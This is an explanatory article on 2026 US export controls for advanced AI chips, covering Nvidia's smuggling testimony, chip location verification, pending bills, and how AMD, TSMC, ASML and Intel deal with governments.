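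The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applies to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell B200s. This is low, since developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. BIS adds linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by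 spreading a customer over several of them.

The rule also covers a later change of use. For example, a data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

BIS now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in these countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

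The effects were quick, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. *No Red Flags* also points out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

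On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress, Nvidia announced that it will apply the new licensing rule to data centres worldwide and require "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to use a tool that checks who is using the chips and where. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, calls this a pivot for Huang, who had lobbied for years to loosen the rules. Nvidia also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit the types and number of chips that can go to countries of concern.

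### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

For years Huang and Nvidia said that nobody was diverting the company's best chips to China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

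Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, probably 750,000 to a million of them. That is a quarter of the capacity that AMD agreed to supply to OpenAI. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it first ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much.

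The estimate goes well beyond this evidence. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, enough to buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. At around 15 kilowatts per server, they would draw some 0.4 gigawatts. The other 1.1 gigawatts in the estimate would have to come from earlier years and other routes, such as re-exports from the US, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source. Its figures for those years and routes rely mostly on private sources and on a model that it sells to subscribers. The trade figures are strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't show what Nvidia knew, and the estimated total could be far too high or too low.

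Senators spent much of the hearing on what Nvidia knew. In his opening statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". US export rules use a broader test than belief. Under them, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A company could therefore break the rules without believing that its customer was a smuggler.

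Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, at least five months later. He told Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and thought the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Yet he also told Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and that his earlier assurances were "not a lie". Huang may well have believed what he said, but he had a poor basis for reassuring anyone if Megaspeed had kept Nvidia from inspecting some of the boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

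Warren also asked whether Nvidia had been accurate about the risk of Chinese military use when it applied for licences. Huang said the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with his broader argument that the main benefit of selling American chips to China is Chinese dependence on them, though it may be true of weapons systems.

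Members of both parties objected to Jensen Huang's answers. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she could not tell whether she was hearing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested his mistakes came from arrogance, and her colleague Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening remarks that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Southeast Asia. The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

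### Checking where a chip is

Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own. BIS would struggle too, since it has few staff to follow chips through a chain of dealers in several countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a technical remedy in which the chips themselves show roughly where they are.

In the simplest version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light is slower in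 optical fibre and networks add delays.

The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without getting the secret key out of the chip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese mainland or the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A server in Bangkok would need a tighter limit, because the Chinese border is less than 1,000 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, found that a software system of this kind would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

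A smuggler can evade a location check by disconnecting the chip, although inspectors would at least know to look for chips that had not responded for a long time. The check also would not detect remote access, because a chip rented to a Chinese customer may be exactly where its owner says it is.

Location verification only reports where a chip is, and the chip keeps working whatever the result, whereas a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. A designer could combine the two by making a chip shut down when it fails the location check, which may be why people so often confuse them in the debate.

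David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, attacked kill switches and backdoors in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post called them single points of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be firm, as Chinese regulators had just accused it of building a backdoor into the H20. But the post accepted optional software under the user's control, so Nvidia's position leaves room for location checks.

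That December Nvidia revealed software that could report a chip's location. Customers would install it themselves, and Nvidia would receive data without being able to control the chip, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia now promotes its tracking software as Fleet Intelligence, and has required neoclouds outside the US to use it since 30 November 2026. The requirement is consistent with the company's objection to kill switches, but largely abandons the idea that tracking should be the customer's choice. Nvidia expects the programme to cover more than 100,000 chips in the field. That is a modest start for a company that sells millions, and smugglers' shell companies are the customers least likely to install the software honestly.

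Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former physicist, wants the law to require location checks. Reuters reported in 2025 that his proposal would give the Commerce Department six months to write the regulations, and that Google already tracked its own AI chips in this way for security. Foster also joined the sponsors of the House version of the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in May 2025. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, the act's text says it does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia's objection to kill switches is therefore no reason to oppose the act, though the company could still object to the cost or to how customers abroad would see it.

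### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026 congressional leaders were attaching the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Lawmakers had first moved to add all three in July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott endorsed the measures on the day of Huang's hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

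| Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | More power for Congress over exports of advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Companies must track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment |

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes the first two this way. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so Nvidia could still apply to sell it, and Huang's policy of selling older chips would continue in a weaker form.

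Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who champions the act, reminded Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had lobbied a year earlier to keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. "Now you're saying you're for it?" he asked.

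## AMD, TSMC, ASML and Intel in their dealings with governments

AMD sells its AI chips under the same export rules as Nvidia, and Lisa Su has argued for looser ones much more quietly than Jensen Huang. Governments have told the chiefs of TSMC, ASML and Intel where to build factories and which customers to drop, and in Intel's case who should run the company.

### AMD

Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, alongside Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The main export question that week was the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration measure that would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration had just said it would rescind the rule.

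Su gave the senators five priorities: building computing capacity faster, open technical standards, more chipmaking in the US, training and attracting talent, and export rules that balance security with sales. On exports, she warned that partners who can't get American technology will choose alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). This applies Huang's argument about Huawei to the world outside China. Su's prepared statement asked for clear and consistent rules drawn up with industry, so PYMNTS overstated her position when it reported that the company leaders wanted the controls lifted. Later that month Huang called the controls on China a failure.

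Intrator asked for controls "calibrated" to deal with security risks while spreading American AI abroad. His interest was less obvious than Su's because CoreWeave buys chips instead of making them. Looser rules would bring it more foreign competition for Nvidia's supply, but would also make it easier for CoreWeave to build data centres overseas.

Senator Maria Cantwell then asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. Su and Intrator said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it", though he thought it could help, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The agency's standards are usually voluntary, and these would apply mostly to AI developers like Altman's company, so the two hardware chiefs were agreeing to something that would place little burden on their own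 companies.

By the time of the hearing, AMD had lost most of its AI chip sales in China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export licence for the MI308, which AMD had designed for Chinese customers, and AMD expected to lose about $1.5 billion in sales that year. In August it agreed, on the same terms as Nvidia, to pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The agreement was also odd as security policy, since a payment to the US Treasury would not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

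Su said in December 2025 that AMD had some licences to sell MI308s to China and was ready to pay the government 15% of those sales. AMD sold about $390 million worth of the chips there in the last quarter of that year, and 15% of that would be about $58 million. In January 2026 the administration extended its 25% tariff on the H200 to the MI308. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form.

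The licences have since brought AMD little business. In November 2026 Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* reported that AMD had still not shipped 300,000 chips it was permitted to export to China, a figure disclosed by the US House of Representatives. To get a licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, an exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips. This is difficult to promise because AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, which has little capacity to spare.

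AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong for about $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, mostly for products other than AI chips. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) describes a China strategy based on AI-capable personal computers, software developers and university partnerships. Su therefore has less to gain than Huang if Washington relaxes the rules on data-centre chips, and more to lose if it restricts American chip sales to China more broadly. That may explain her milder tone. AMD seems to have pushed harder in private. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that both companies were lobbying the White House to weaken or remove the China provisions in the annual defence bill.

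AMD now faces its own questions about diversion. On 19 November 2026 the investigative outlet Hunterbrook Media reported finding AMD firmware (the software that starts up a processor) in server updates from IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the US had put on its trade blacklist in March 2025. At least six newer versions of the firmware had appeared in IEIT's updates since then. AMD's shares fell by about 8% on the day of the report. *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) notes that an investment fund affiliated with Hunterbrook had bet that the shares would fall.

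Hunterbrook did not establish whether the firmware came from AMD, a distributor or another partner, or whether anyone had a licence to supply it. Six versions of the firmware suggest a working supply route rather than one stray file. AMD told Bloomberg that it complies with US export law and that Hunterbrook had distorted AMD's business practices, according to 정 [Jeong] (2026), in *AMD, 中 수출 제재 위반 의혹에 주가 8% 급락*.

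### TSMC

Morris Chang built TSMC on the assumption that a factory in Taiwan could make chips for designers anywhere and ship them anywhere. In December 2022, at a ceremony for the company's new plant in Arizona, he said globalisation and free trade were "almost dead" and that he did not expect them to return. In October 2024 he told TSMC's employees that free trade in the most advanced chips had died.

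Chang had earlier called the American effort to bring chipmaking home an expensive "exercise in futility", because he estimated that chips cost about 50% more to make in the US than in Taiwan. But in 2023 he said he supported American efforts to slow China's progress in chips.

His successor, C.C. Wei, has gone along with what Washington wants. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022 and $65 billion in 2024, when the Biden administration awarded the company $6.6 billion in grants. President Trump threatened tariffs instead. In March 2025 Wei joined him at the White House to announce another $100 billion for three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

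In a trade deal of January 2026, the US lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the US. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to America, which Taiwan's vice-premier called impossible. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries have more reason to defend the island while it makes chips they can't get elsewhere. Taiwan's government restricts how soon TSMC may take its newest processes abroad, so Wei has to respond to American demands within those limits.

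Wei also has to judge whether AI companies will keep buying what those factories make. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" about it, because TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on plant and equipment that year and a mistake would be a disaster. He had spent months questioning the big cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they had the money to pay. This was a better test than counting orders, though it still relied on companies to judge their own spending. Nvidia's sales have since more than doubled in a year, so he has been right so far.

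#### Whose chips is a foundry making?

A foundry makes chips to its customers' designs and may not know what a chip is for or who will end up with it. In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government.

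BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof, so foundries now have to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip for data centres. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means more advanced.) A later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on a BIS-approved chip designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that meets set criteria for authorisation. Foundries could also clear a chip by checking technical characteristics such as its number of transistors, a test that a phone processor would normally pass and a large AI chip would fail.

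According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule of November 2026 narrowed these routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. TSMC can no longer use its own technical checks to clear advanced chips for the affected Chinese customers. Those chips now need a US export licence unless an exception applies.

According to the Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter, TSMC then halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below. It is generally limiting these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Its staff must also check a customer's parent company, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, even when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or Japan. Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too.

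BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China. Until 19 November, some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to another of Reuters' sources. The rule has therefore cut off important access, but it also covers chips unrelated to data centres. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points to chips for phones, televisions and cars, many of which use decade-old processes.

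The Chinese designers' obvious alternative is SMIC, which already can't make enough advanced chips for Huawei. In the short run, new customers would compete with Huawei for the same production lines. Over several years, their orders would also help SMIC pay for more lines. Huang warns about this effect when he argues for selling Nvidia's chips in China.

### ASML

Governments regulate ASML's lithography machines by how fine a pattern they can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. SMIC uses immersion machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

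| Machine | Sales to China in late 2026 | Under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | None; ASML has never shipped one there | No change |
| Newer immersion DUV | Dutch licence required since September 2023 | No sales or servicing |
| Older immersion DUV | Dutch licence required since September 2024 | No sales or servicing |

The US pressed the Netherlands for each of these steps. It also has some legal power over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts, including EUV light sources built in San Diego. In October 2023 the US used that power to restrict sales of two older immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing those models.

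Peter Wennink ran ASML through most of this period. In July 2024, three months after he retired, he told the Dutch radio station BNR that the arguments over China rested on ideology rather than facts, content or data. ASML had served customers in China for 30 years, he said, and had obligations to them and to its staff there. He had lobbied Washington against restrictions he thought too tight, and had also complained to Chinese politicians when he thought ASML's intellectual property was at risk. Wennink had a point about obligations, but Washington's case did have a factual basis. A year earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, which showed that a Chinese foundry could make such chips with DUV machines.

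Christophe Fouquet told the Dutch newspaper *NRC* in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in chipmaking. If the gap is that wide, selling China older machines does little to reduce the West's lead, and it gives Chinese factories less reason to pay for a domestic substitute. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made a similar point about substitutes when he argued against the MATCH Act in October 2026, saying that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

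China was already trying to build its own EUV machine, which is a problem for both men's arguments. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. ASML sold DUV machines to China throughout the project, so legal sales did not remove the incentive to copy ASML, although a complete ban might have increased it. A Chinese machine that worked well by 2030 would make Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years look too long.

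#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

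The servicing ban may matter more than the ban on sales. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) notes that the bill covers servicing of machines ASML has already delivered. Chinese factories bought these in large numbers before and after the first controls. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment by trained engineers, so without ASML's help the factories would gradually produce fewer usable chips.

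The Dutch government has done most of the public arguing. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November his ministry said that measures reaching beyond a country's own borders were "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) reported a week later that the Dutch parliament was rallying behind ASML. The ministry's objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if the restrictions were wise. But the Netherlands has tightened its own rules several times after American pressure, so Congress has some reason to expect it to do so again.

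According to Faisal, Tim Scott was the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed to put the act into the defence bill. If the act becomes law in December with its deadline unchanged, the Dutch will have until about May 2027.

#### Fouquet and European AI

In July 2025 ASML joined more than 40 other European companies in asking the European Union to delay the main obligations of its AI Act for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and would make European companies less competitive. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

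Mistral, the French AI developer, was also behind that request. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11%. Fouquet said that ASML would use Mistral's models in its machines and its research. The investment gave ASML, Europe's most valuable technology company, a direct interest in how strictly Europe regulates AI models, in addition to its existing interest in selling machines to make AI chips.

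### Intel

Pat Gelsinger spent much of his first two years as Intel's chief executive persuading Congress to subsidise American chip factories. He testified to the Senate, attended the 2022 State of the Union address, where President Biden praised Intel's planned factories in Ohio, and postponed their groundbreaking when the subsidy bill stalled. Congress passed the bill that summer as the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion for manufacturing grants.

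Intel won the largest award, but the money came slowly. The government proposed $8.5 billion in March 2024 and settled on $7.9 billion that November, after giving Intel a separate contract worth up to $3 billion to make chips for the military. Intel's board pushed Gelsinger out days later. The government was to pay the award as Intel reached construction and production targets, and the company had received $2.2 billion by August 2025. Intel has put off opening its first Ohio factory until at least 2030.

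#### The demand for Tan's resignation

Lip-Bu Tan took over as Intel's chief executive in March 2025 after a long career as a technology investor. Reuters found that he and funds he controlled had invested at least $200 million in hundreds of Chinese companies between 2012 and 2024, some of them linked to the Chinese military. In July 2025 Cadence, a design software company that Tan led until 2021, agreed to plead guilty to selling its tools to a Chinese military university. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's board about both matters in early August.

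On 7 August Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Tan told Intel's employees the same day that there was "misinformation" about his past roles and that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards. He went to the White House four days later, and Trump praised him afterwards. On 22 August Intel and the government announced that the government would become a shareholder.

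The order of events makes it hard to rule out that Tan gave up the shares to keep his job, though nobody has shown that he did. The president dropped the demand without saying whether the conflict of interest remained.

#### What the government got

The government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, when the market price that day was $24.80. It paid the $8.9 billion with money it had already promised Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for the military chips. Intel had expected to receive this money without selling any shares. In return for the stake, Intel no longer had to meet the targets attached to the grants.

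The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but it can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%.

Intel's shares ended 2025 at about $37, which made the full block worth about $16 billion, $7 billion more than the government paid. Each $10 change in the share price moves the block's value by about $4.3 billion.

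The case for the stake is that Intel is the only American company that both develops and runs the most advanced kind of chip factory. TSMC's plants in Arizona depend on research done in Taiwan, which China could blockade or attack. If Intel sold or closed its foundry business, the US would have no domestic alternative. The warrant makes a sale more expensive for Intel's shareholders. Taxpayers also gain if Intel recovers, whereas with a grant all of that gain would have gone to its existing owners.

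The old grants paid Intel for building factories, but the new agreement dropped those conditions. The government now holds a share in the whole company, including its processor business, so it would profit if Tan raised the share price by building less.

Ownership also gives the Commerce Department, which negotiated the deal, an interest in decisions it is supposed to make impartially. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules on export licences for Intel and for AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors. BIS also lists semiconductors among the imports that the department has investigated for their effect on national security, a step that can lead to tariffs. A high tariff on Taiwanese chips would hurt TSMC and probably raise the value of the government's Intel shares. The government's promise to vote with Intel's board does not prevent this conflict of interest, because none of these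 powers depends on a shareholder's vote. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could harm its business abroad, where it makes about three-quarters of its sales.

Intel's factories need outside customers more than they need an owner willing to wait for profits. In July 2025 the company said it might stop developing its next manufacturing process, 14A, if no large customer committed to it. Nvidia agreed that September to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop processors with it, but did not promise to use its factories.
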